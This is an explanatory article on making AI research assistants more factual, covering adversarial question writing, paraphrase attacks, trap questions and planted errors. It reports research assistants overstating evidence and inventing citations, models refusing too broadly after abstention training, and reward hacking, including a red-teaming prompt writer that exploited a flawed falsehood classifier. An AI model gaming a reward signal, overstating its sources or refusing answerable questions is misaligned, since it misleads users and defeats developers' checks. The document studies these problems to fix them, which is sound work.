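# Adversarial examples and user error reports as training signals for more factual research assistants

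## Factual errors in research assistants and the training that can reduce them

A research assistant is a system that answers research questions by searching for sources, reading them and summarising them. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Elicit, for example, works with academic papers, while the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run many web searches before writing a report with citations. People use these systems to save reading time, so they often have not read the paper an answer cites and cannot tell when the answer gets it wrong.

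Developers can look for these mistakes by writing or choosing questions that the model is likely to answer wrongly (adversarial examples), or by collecting signs from users that an answer was wrong (user reports). They can then train the model to avoid such mistakes. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as a mistake.

### False claims, unsupported claims and invented sources

Suppose that in a trial, 12 of 100 treated patients had a stroke, compared with 21 of 100 controls. An assistant that cites the trial and writes that treatment halved the risk would be wrong. The risk fell by 9 percentage points, from 21% to 12%, which is a relative reduction of 43%.

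The assistant's sentence lacks faithfulness, which is agreement between a claim and the source cited for it. Faithfulness is different from truth. If larger trials later showed that the drug does halve the risk, the sentence would be true but would still misreport this paper. If the paper's own abstract had miscalculated the result as a halving, an assistant that repeated it would be faithful but wrong. Sometimes the assistant supports its claim with an invented source, such as a five-year follow-up study with plausible authors and a journal.

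A quick search will usually expose the made-up follow-up study. Catching the error in "halved" requires opening the paper, finding the two counts and dividing one by the other. A false claim that repeats its source correctly is harder still to catch, because the evidence against it is outside the source and experts may not agree on it.

### What Elicit's builders reported in 2022

Ought, the non-profit machine-learning lab that first built Elicit, ran into unfaithful summaries early. In a comment on Ought's 2022 post *Elicit* on the forum LessWrong, a reader worried about a wrongly extracted figure in a biomedical answer asked how the team dealt with hallucination, meaning model output that has no basis in the source or in fact. The team replied that faithfulness was still an open problem. It had so far relied mostly on imitative finetuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.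 This had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which the team called "obviously still unacceptable". The team thought it would still need other remedies, including training on human preferences, adversarially generated data, and feedback from users who highlight where the model is wrong. The rest of its list was mostly ways to check an answer: verifier models, smaller verification steps, debate, a record of the support for each statement, and votes among models with different training data.

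The reply did not explain how the team had arrived at 10%. The figure fits the user guide of the same spring, in which Ought (2022) advised people to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate. According to the guide, Elicit turned a question into keywords, fetched up to 1,000 titles and abstracts from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, ranked them with two models and kept the top eight. A version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote a short takeaway from each abstract. Ought had finetuned it on roughly 2,000 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a good takeaway. Ought warned that Elicit could misidentify what a number referred to, and that it summarised bad studies the same way as good ones.

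Before finetuning, Ought's team put a few worked examples into the model's instructions, and the resulting claims were often irrelevant, hard to understand and sometimes made up. The first finetuned model wrote clearer and more relevant claims but hallucinated more. Hallucinations fell only after a series of further finetuning runs on increasingly better datasets. Ought did not explain the initial increase. Perhaps the first examples taught the model to write a crisp one-sentence answer sooner than they taught it to stay within the abstract.

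### The training methods in words

Imitative finetuning is usually called supervised finetuning. People write or correct answers, and training adjusts the model to make those answers more probable, word by word. For the trial above, an example would pair the question with an answer that gives both counts and the 43%. The method works well for teaching a task. But the model is trained only on good answers, so it gets no signal that "halved" would have been wrong, and training usually gives the key figure no more weight than the filler words around it.

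Preference training also uses comparisons between answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues used it to train an early research assistant, a version of GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. They first finetuned the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people who answered questions with the same browser. Then they collected about 21,500 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a person's judgement of which was better. Every answer had to come with passages from the pages it relied on, so that labellers could judge its accuracy without researching the question themselves.

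A separate model, called the reward model, learns from the pairs to give any answer a single score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. It can then score answers that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the assistant repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The assistant learns whatever the score favours, so if admitting ignorance receives no reward, it learns to guess. The reward model also only imitates human judgement, and an assistant trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being better, which is known as reward hacking. Nakano and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the finetuned model.

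They also tried the simpler method of having the finetuned model write 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. People preferred these answers to the finetuned model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the same pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the assistant from changing too much. DPO takes less compute and is easier to run than reinforcement learning. In its basic form, though, the pairs are fixed in advance, so the assistant learns only from the mistakes in those pairs, not from new ones it starts to make during training.

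All the preference methods depend on the judgement of the person who chose between the two answers. WebGPT's labellers could annotate answers, but training used only their overall verdict of better, worse or equal. Suppose one answer says "halved" in a well-organised paragraph and the other gives the correct 43% in a clumsy one. A labeller who doesn't redo the division will probably pick the first, and the reward model will learn from that choice. Even if the labeller picks the second, the reward model gets no information about which sentence decided the choice.

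### Elicit's later doubts

In *Factored Verification*, a post written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, Elicit's researchers argued that a non-expert cannot spot subtle mistakes in a technical summary of several papers. Training on such a person's preferences could therefore favour summaries that look good and tell a compelling story the literature doesn't support. The post gave no experiment on this point, so the argument is best read as a concern from developers trying to fix their own product.

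They instead broke each summary into single claims and had a model check each one against the source. The false claims and the checking model's reasoning went into one critique, which the summarising model used to revise its text. If the check found nothing wrong, the summary stayed as it was, so the model could not "correct" a true statement. This precaution mattered, as hallucinations rose by 37% when the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own summary. With claim-by-claim critiques, hallucinations per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4, from 0.62 to 0.49 for ChatGPT and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2.

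In a small sample the team checked by hand, people at first missed over half of the real hallucinations and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. GPT-4 overestimated the number of hallucinations by about 50%. The direction of the changes is therefore easier to trust than the absolute numbers.

### Error rates in 2026

Invented sources are now the easiest error to deal with. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, mostly from 2025 or earlier. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it, though this could include real pages that the archive had missed. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of addresses were invented. When the researchers gave three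 models a link-checking tool, dead links of all kinds fell below 1% of citations. Many authors evidently don't check their citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 2025 alone produced 146,932 hallucinated citations.

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In tests of models from late 2025 and early 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that over 94% of the leading models' links worked, but that the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may somewhat understate how often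 the models' sources support their claims, because the models ran in the researchers' own agent and the scoring software attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant the source to support.

The most recent broad measurement, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), measures how often the main conclusions in reports by seven systems go further than their evidence. For each conclusion, one model searched the report's cited documents for support, another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it, and a third graded the result from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence. Across four sets of questions, 23–32% of conclusions from OpenAI's Luna 5.6 were graded 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus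 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. In the trial example, an assistant could get the 43% right and still get a bad grade if it wrote that the drug "cuts strokes by 43%" without saying that this came from one trial of 200 people.

Language models did all the grading in that study, and human experts can be less critical. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three tools the same 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Two specialists, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, found the syntheses largely accurate but short on insight. However, the tools also misclassified between 40% and 79% of the articles that mention the plume only in passing, labeling them as substantial treatments of it. The two studies may be compatible, because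 a text can get most of its details right and still overstate what its sources contain.

Wrong numbers are also often real numbers used in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple check that the number appears somewhere in the files let 87–95% of these through. The same check would pass an answer that said 21 of the 100 treated patients had a stroke.

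*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked current GPT-6 and Claude models whether research questions taken from newly accepted papers had already been studied. The models claimed 43 times that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the same models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. The questions were chosen to be new, so these figures don't give a general error rate. But the models could evidently recognise most of the errors they made in ordinary answers, which is some encouragement for training.

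### Why random samples hold few of the remaining errors

The simplest way to get training data is to draw ordinary questions at random, let the assistant answer them and pay people to label the results. This method finds fewer errors as the assistant improves. At Elicit's 10% misrepresentation rate, a labeller who checks 1,000 claims will find about 100 misrepresentations. At 1%, the labeller will find about ten, and these may all be different kinds of mistake, with only one involving a mishandled relative reduction.

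Preference pairs also teach the model less about facts as its errors become rarer. A pair teaches about facts mainly when one answer contains an error that the other avoids. If errors occur independently, that happens in 18 pairs out of 100 when one answer in ten contains an error, and in about two when one in a hundred does. The real numbers are probably lower, since a hard question tends to produce errors in both answers. In most of the other pairs, the labeller chooses on clarity, length or tone, and the reward model learns to score those.

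Errors also cluster around certain kinds of requests. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested tools on cardiology questions and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten of its references (17%), nine of them on one broad, emerging topic. A test limited to short requests on established topics would have missed the problem.

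The argument from rarity is weaker for overstatement. If between a quarter and nine tenths of an assistant's main conclusions overstate the evidence, a random sample will contain many errors, but too few people will notice them. A labeller who misses the error in "halved" marks the answer as correct, and the model is then trained on the mistake. Deliberately searching for errors still helps, because someone who builds a question around 12 of 100 and 21 of 100 knows beforehand what the answer has to be. A user who has the trial's paper at hand has a similar advantage over a hired labeller. In 2022, Ought was already interested in cases where users can give good feedback and contractors can't.

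## Finding questions that the assistant answers wrongly

Developers can look for an assistant's mistakes before users encounter them through repeated rounds of testing and retraining. Someone proposes a question, the assistant answers it, and a checker (a person, a search-based tool or another model) compares the answer with the evidence. If the answer is wrong, someone writes the correct response and adds it to the training data. The developers then retrain the assistant and repeat the process with the new version.

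In the stroke trial, for example, a question writer may suspect that the assistant makes mistakes with relative reductions. She asks how many patients in each group had a stroke, and it gives both counts correctly. She then asks whether the drug at least halved the number of strokes, and it answers yes. The checker compares the counts in the paper, 12 and 21, and marks the answer wrong. The correct answer is "no", with the two counts and the 43% reduction.

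One wrongly answered question teaches the model little, so the question writer looks for the same weakness with other drugs and outcomes. Once the retrained assistant answers those questions correctly, she has to find a different weakness.

### Three rounds of people against a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this loop on natural language inference in *Adversarial NLI*. In this task, a model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The task resembles checking a research assistant's claim against the source it cites.

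Paid crowd workers each received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement to fit it. They saw the model's guess immediately. If the guess was right, they tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it was wrong, they wrote down why they thought the statement had fooled the model. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke any ties. Workers earned a bonus for each model error that the checkers confirmed.

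The first round used BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, on the new statements along with older data, and had the workers try to make it fail. For the third round, they retrained it and added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. Between the first and second rounds, the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4, and the share of statements that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% to 8%. Some of this improvement probably came from the switch to RoBERTa.

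Comparing versions of RoBERTa shows the effect of the new data more clearly. Trained without it, RoBERTa got 33% of the adversarial test statements from the three rounds right, no better than guessing. Trained with the data from all three rounds, it got 54% right. Its accuracy on two older test sets of ordinary statements changed by less than half a percentage point.

### Wrong labels among the apparent errors

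The model disagreed with the writer's label in 18.5% of the examples that Nie and colleagues collected, but checkers confirmed a model error in only 9.5% of all examples. So about half of the apparent errors were doubtful. The share that checkers confirmed fell as the model improved, from 62% in the first round to 49% in the second and third.

Arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose that each statement is either correct or incorrect, that writers mislabel 5% of them, and that the model independently misjudges 10%. Out of 1,000 statements, the model will misjudge about 95 that are correctly labeled. It will also judge about 45 mislabeled statements correctly, but these will look like errors because its answers disagree with the labels. Label mistakes then make up about a third of the apparent errors. If the model's error rate falls to 1% and the writers' rate stays the same, roughly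 10 of the apparent errors will be real and 50 will be label mistakes, which is more than four fifths of the total. Training on these mislabeled statements would teach the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Adding more checkers can help but costs more, and crowd workers may not be able to check questions about research papers. Some questions also have no agreed answer. Two careful experts could disagree about whether a drug that reduced strokes by 43% "roughly halved" them, and whichever label the developers chose would teach the model something arbitrary. It is safer to ask whether the drug at least halved strokes, and to store the two stroke counts with the question so that anyone can check the label later. Developers can also get a label they can trust by planting a mistake in a correct answer.

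### Adversarial questions compared with ordinary ones

Adversarial questions take longer to write and check than ordinary ones, so developers need to know whether they are worth the extra time. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of this with 741 question writers. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers appeared in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage. Writers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model answered wrongly, so they could double their pay. The work took seven months and cost about $50,000.

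The researchers then built training sets with the same passages and the same number of questions per passage, so that the sets differed only in how the questions were written. Each set in the comparison with BERT had about 11,300 training questions.

On adversarial tests from an earlier project, RoBERTa did 6 to 10 percentage points better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. But BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of 12 outside datasets, which included news, trivia, school textbooks and biomedical papers. On six of those nine, the gap was more than ten points. On the biomedical set, which is the closest to a research assistant's work, BERT gave the exact answer 35% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on questions that had fooled it.

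People asked different kinds of questions when they were trying to fool a model. In a held-out set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in a matching random sample of questions written against BERT and 50 in a matching set of questions that had fooled it. BERT may have been good at answering questions about dates, which would have given writers a reason to ask about something else. They also asked more questions that required numerical reasoning. A few ignored their instructions and set puzzles about the passage itself that an encyclopedia reader would have no reason to ask, such as finding a number one less than the largest number in it.

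Kaushik and colleagues also trained on a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those the model had answered correctly. This usually worked better than training only on the questions that had fooled it, on both the adversarial and the outside tests. Adding 23,100 existing questions to each training set narrowed the gap with ordinary data on several datasets. Developers should probably keep the questions that the model answers correctly, since they cost nothing extra and make the training set more balanced.

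### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

That study collected questions against a fixed model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when researchers keep collecting examples and retraining the model over many rounds. The team returned to natural language inference and used only ten paragraphs, so that a model could improve quickly from round to round. In each of 20 rounds, which took about a day each, crowd workers wrote 550 statements under each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. At least three other workers labelled each statement. The researchers kept it if all three agreed or, after two more had voted, if four out of five did.

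The models were tested on almost 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without using a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After that, more ordinary data helped very little, while adversarial data kept helping, though each adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the continually updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

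The adversarial statements were longer, more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and contained fewer clues to their labels. A model given only the statement, without the paragraph, could correctly predict the label for 75% of ordinary statements and 70% of adversarial ones. A model trained on statements with fewer such clues is more likely to learn to use the paragraph.

This result is consistent with the randomised study because the two teams tested different things. Kaushik and colleagues tested how well the training carried over to new kinds of text and question. Wallace and colleagues mainly tested the model on new statements about paragraphs it had already trained on. When they tried two outside test sets, none of the three training methods changed the model's performance much. Twenty rounds can cover most of what there is to ask about ten paragraphs, whereas a single round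 over thousands of passages mostly yields examples of what one model happened to be bad at.

The models' starting points also differed, though this probably explains less. The model in the 20-round study had already learned the task from large ordinary datasets, and the adversarial statements added to that training. But in the randomised study, adding existing questions to both training sets did not close the gap. After this addition, BERT gave the exact answer on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages, 48% of the time when its training included the questions that had fooled it and 57% when it included the ordinary ones instead.

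All these models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a present-day assistant, but the dependence on coverage probably will. A tool that only answers questions about clinical trials could go through many rounds of questions about how trials report their results. Developers of an assistant for all of science can't afford 20 rounds in every field, and a few rounds of questions from whichever experts they can hire may improve its answers in those experts' fields and do little for the rest.

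### Letting a model search for failures

People also find errors slowly. In *Adversarial NLI*, each confirmed error took almost five minutes on average, even though a crowd worker could read each passage in a minute. A language model can propose thousands of questions in five minutes, but developers need an automatic way to tell when the target model has failed. If they already had a reliable one, they could use it to filter the target's answers.

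In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) therefore began without a classifier and built one along the way. They wanted to find prompts that made a version of GPT-3 produce false statements, and they worked in three stages.

In the "explore" stage, the researchers collected a wide range of the model's output. They prompted it with phrases such as "A weird fact:" and removed the text that looked least like factual claims. To avoid thousands of near-duplicates, they grouped the statements by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups.

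In the "establish" stage, the team decided what would count as a failure. Contractors labelled 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team had added "neither" after reading the output, because much of it, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", was opinion, too vague or too obscure to judge. Of the statements, 60% were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The team trained a group of five classifiers on these labels.

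The "exploit" stage used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write prompts. The model received a reward when the classifiers labeled GPT-3's continuation false, and another when its prompts differed from one another. Without the second reward, it wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 out of 100 samples. With both rewards, the share of GPT-3's output that the classifiers labeled false rose from 30% to 74%. The prompts were mostly about American politics, and the continuations touched on subjects that attract a lot of misinformation.

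The team then repeated the search with a classifier trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 true and false claims. By the classifier's count, this worked even better, with 95% of the continuations judged false. But when the researchers read the continuations, they found no particular tendency toward falsehood. Many were toxic or violent and made no factual claim. Because CREAK has only two labels, the classifier had to label such text either true or false. It chose false, and the prompt writer learned to exploit this, which is reward hacking in the search for errors rather than in the assistant itself.

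The missing third category was probably not the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues also had ChatGPT label their 20,000 statements, with "neither" as an option. Its labels matched the human contractors' for only 54% of the statements, and classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were just as easy to exploit.

The successful search has weaknesses too. The classifiers recognised only 44% of the false statements in a held-out sample, and many of the political continuations were garbled, so the 74% figure is a poor estimate of how often GPT-3 was wrong. The evidence that the ready-made classifier failed is stronger, because the researchers could see the failure by reading the output.

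Common knowledge would also be the wrong standard for a research assistant. The contractors labelled the claim that camels store water in their humps as true, because most people believe it, and labelled the blue whale's record size as "neither". Most claims in a research answer are about things few people know. Labellers would need to compare each claim with its source and have a category for claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

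### Rewordings that change the answer

Another kind of search avoids most of the labelling. It starts with a question that the model answers correctly and looks for a paraphrase that the model answers wrongly. The correct answer is already known, as long as the paraphrase preserves the question's meaning.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 347 multiple-choice exam questions that all its target models could answer. One model proposed rewordings. The program kept those that made a target model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, and a stronger model checked that the meaning had not changed. The program then repeated the process on the remaining rewordings, usually for about 30 rounds. A typical change turned "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" into a sentence about doubling p to get 24.

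An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong choice with a false or unfaithful explanation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the success rate was 37%, compared with 10% for 30 attempts with the original wording. For Llama-3-8B, it was 81%, but the original wording already produced an error in 64% of cases. Much of a high success rate over 30 attempts can therefore come from ordinary variation between answers. The study did not use the successful attacks to train models.

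Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested a setting closer to that of a research assistant. They gave the model a source along with the question and changed only the question's wording, so a bad search could not explain a failure. Across five commercial models, including three versions of GPT-5, the rewording made between 10% and 70% of previously faithful answers unfaithful. They too only attacked the models and did not train on the results.

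The highest failure rates, 35% to 70%, came from a dataset whose sources contain deliberate falsehoods. A "faithful" answer in this dataset repeats the falsehood, and a model fails if it relies on knowledge from its training instead. This is a fair test of faithfulness, but developers might not want to train against every such failure. The rates were 12% to 51% on long financial documents and 10% to 40% on general passages. These two ranges are probably better guides to research use, although the commercial models tested were mostly small, fast ones.

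In the attacks on commercial models, only 11% to 20% of the failures involved unsupported or fabricated content. About 23% involved refusing, hedging or claiming to have too little information, and 29% to 36% involved a bad inference from evidence the model had read correctly. Developers who want to train on such cases would have to sort them first, because a model that wrongly abstained needs different training from one that made something up.

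Two studies did train on rewordings. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had two commercial models reword exam questions and kept the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. He then finetuned three small models to restate each question, reword it themselves and check that they would still choose the same answer. On general knowledge, all three became more consistent, and their accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, which can happen because a model that repeats the same wrong answer still counts as consistent.

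Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write the rewordings. It first learned to vary the language while keeping the meaning. It was then rewarded only when a question-answering model that had got the original question right got the reworded version wrong. The rewordings also caused errors in models not used in the training. Of the questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it got 6% to 10% wrong after one rewording, and 15% to 26% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. For small open models, the rate with five rewordings was often above 80%.

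The team then finetuned Qwen3-8B on these rewordings. On the dataset that had supplied the training questions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6% to 17%. On a second dataset, the share rose from 4% to 8%. The gains were similar when other models wrote the test rewordings, so Qwen had not just adapted to one model's style. However, the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording fell, from 38% to 35% on the first dataset and from 24% to 23% on the second. Finetuning made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer, but did not increase the number it could answer. The model also answered from memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would help a model read a paper more faithfully.

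This method works only if the reworded question keeps its original meaning. In a sample that two people checked for Liang and colleagues, one rejected 23% of the rewordings that the automatic checker had accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Small changes in wording can change which answers to a research question are correct. For example, "How much did the drug reduce the risk of stroke?" can be answered with 43% or 9 percentage points, but "By how many percentage points did it reduce the risk?" can only be answered with 9. If a checker treats these questions as equivalent, training may teach the assistant to answer 43 to both.

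### Trap questions

All the questions so far have an answer. A trap question has a false premise or asks for something that isn't in the available sources, so the right response is to say so. Suppose the stroke trial's paper gives no results by sex. A trap question would be:

> According to this paper, how much better did the drug work in women than in men?

An assistant that treats every question as answerable may invent two percentages. A correct response would be:

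> The paper doesn't report results separately for women and men, so it doesn't show whether the drug worked better in either group. Overall, 12 of 100 treated patients and 21 of 100 controls had a stroke.

The second sentence matters because it gives the user the information that the paper does contain. "I don't know" alone would be true but less useful, and the model could more easily overuse it.

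It is hard to check that a paper doesn't answer a question. A checker can confirm that a number is in the paper by finding it once, but has to read the whole paper and any supplement to confirm that it is missing. One way to avoid this search is to start with a question that the paper does answer and remove the fact that the answer depends on.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made competition mathematics problems unanswerable. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, delete a key fact, make a condition vague or contradictory, refer to something that wasn't there, or remove the question itself. One problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The edited version omits the fact that the list starts at 1, so it has no single answer. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement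 learning assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The "hallucination tax" in the title is the drop in how often models abstain after this kind of training, which normally rewards only correct final answers. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and on 8% afterwards. The other three also abstained less.

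The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for writing "I don't know" on those. Every problem included an instruction to reply this way if the model didn't know the answer. With this training, the same Qwen model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable problems instead of 8%. It also abstained more on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, with the rate rising from 9% to 99%. A smaller model that specialised in mathematics hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

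Accuracy usually fell on problems that did have answers. With the 10% mix, most changes were between zero and 5 percentage points, but losses reached 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. With a 50% mix, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for one model and from 36% to 25% for another.

Wrong labels may account for part of this. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of o3-mini's edits were correct, though they had often disagreed before discussing the cases. When an edited problem was still solvable, training rewarded the model for giving up on it. At a 10% mix, faulty edits would make up a little over 1% of all training problems, and a larger mix would raise that share.

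The bigger gap is that the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their models refused factual questions that had an answer. The jump to 99% might reflect good judgement about what is knowable, or it might partly reflect a habit of refusing anything that doesn't look like a mathematics problem. The models are unlikely to refuse mathematics problems indiscriminately, since they still solved most of the ones they could solve before, but the experiment didn't include a similar check for factual questions.

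Developers can guard against this by pairing every trap question with an answerable one. For the question about women and men, the partner could be "How many more strokes were there among the controls than among the treated patients?" The answer is nine, and an assistant that refuses to give it has learned to refuse too broadly. Partners should look as much like the traps as possible. If every question about subgroups is a trap, the model can learn to refuse whenever the word "women" appears, so some of the training papers need to report results by sex.

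An assistant that can search may find the missing result in another paper. If the user asks whether the drug works better in women, the assistant should look for other papers before it abstains, but if the user asks only about this trial's paper, it should say that the result isn't there. The answer can change when someone publishes a new analysis, so developers who reuse such a question need to recheck the answer or limit the question to a fixed set of papers.

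## Planted errors and models trained to find mistakes

A developer who plants a mistake in a correct answer doesn't need anyone to find it afterwards. This sentence reports the stroke trial correctly:

> Of 100 treated patients, 12 had a stroke, compared with 21 of 100 controls.

Swapping the two groups makes it false:

> Of 100 controls, 12 had a stroke, compared with 21 of 100 treated patients.

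A developer who plants an error in a correct sentence already knows where the error is and how to correct it, so no one has to label it. The original and altered sentences also make an unusually clean preference pair. They match in length, tone and structure, so a reward model can't learn to prefer one for its style.

The label can still be wrong. If the original sentence already misreported the paper, training would treat an error as the correct version. If there had been 12 strokes in each group, swapping the groups would have changed nothing. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in peer reviews of computer science papers and guarded against both problems. They edited only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, which summarizes all of a paper's reviews, and had a language model discard edits that left the meaning unchanged.

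Developers can use planted errors to train a detector, which decides whether a source supports a claim, or a critic, which identifies the claim most likely to be wrong in an answer. Either model can then help label answers or reward the assistant during training.

### Common edits

A short program can make the simplest edits. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of ways to measure factual errors in summaries, describes an entity swap, in which the program replaces a name in a summary with another name of the same type. If the new name comes from the same source, the edited summary mixes up things that the source mentions, as with the swapped groups. If it comes from a different document, the summary mentions something absent from the source, such as a hospital that took no part in the trial. Programs can also change numbers and pronouns or insert "not".

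Reversing a cause takes more understanding of the text. If the paper reports that some patients stopped taking the drug because they had a stroke, the edited answer would claim that they had a stroke because they stopped taking the drug. An omission removes something the reader needs, such as the words "in one trial of 200 people" after "the drug cut strokes by 43%". Everything left in the sentence agrees with the paper, so a detector that looks for words or numbers missing from the source will miss the omission.

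Language models can make these subtler edits when told what to change. Lin and colleagues defined nine broad categories of error, including wrong numbers and names, exaggeration, overgeneralisation, bad reasoning and claims attributed to the wrong source. They matched each edit to a suitable sentence, so only sentences containing numbers received number errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) had language models insert errors that undermined the main claims of published papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. They note that an edit can leave traces that make the error trivial to find.

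### Planted and natural errors

Such traces matter in training because a detector can learn to recognise the editing instead of comparing the claim with its source. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on tens of thousands of automatically corrupted news summaries. The detectors got over 90% right on new examples of the same corruptions, but did worse on mistakes that summarisation models had actually made. The best detector got 77% right on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The detectors got 51% to 54% right on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, where guessing would give 50%.

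The edits didn't resemble the models' mistakes. In the BBC summaries, 60% of the errors introduced content that wasn't in the article. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from squeezing sentences together. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. A program that swaps names rarely produces this kind of error.

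When Goyal and Durrett instead trained detectors on 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries, the best one got 79% right on other BBC summaries but only 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail set. Natural errors from one setting may therefore be no better than planted ones for training a detector to work in another.

OpenAI had more success with errors planted by people. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own and harder for people to spot, but critics trained with them did better on both planted and natural bugs than critics trained only on unmodified code. The researchers suspect the planted bugs helped because people agree more about which critique is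 best when they know what the bug is. The critics still reported imaginary bugs more often than human reviewers did.

The peer-review experiment is closer to a research assistant's work, because each claim has to agree with a long technical paper. Four existing detectors were almost useless at telling whether a whole review contained a planted error. Their verdicts correlated at most 0.03 with the correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and colleagues then finetuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the planted errors, which raised the correlation to 0.81. They also tested the finetuned model on 1,161 unedited reviews in which people had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22%. If the errors were in 20 different reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only about one flag in 14 was right.

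The team found that some of the detector's false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing. A research assistant also has to quote such claims when a user asks what a paper says.

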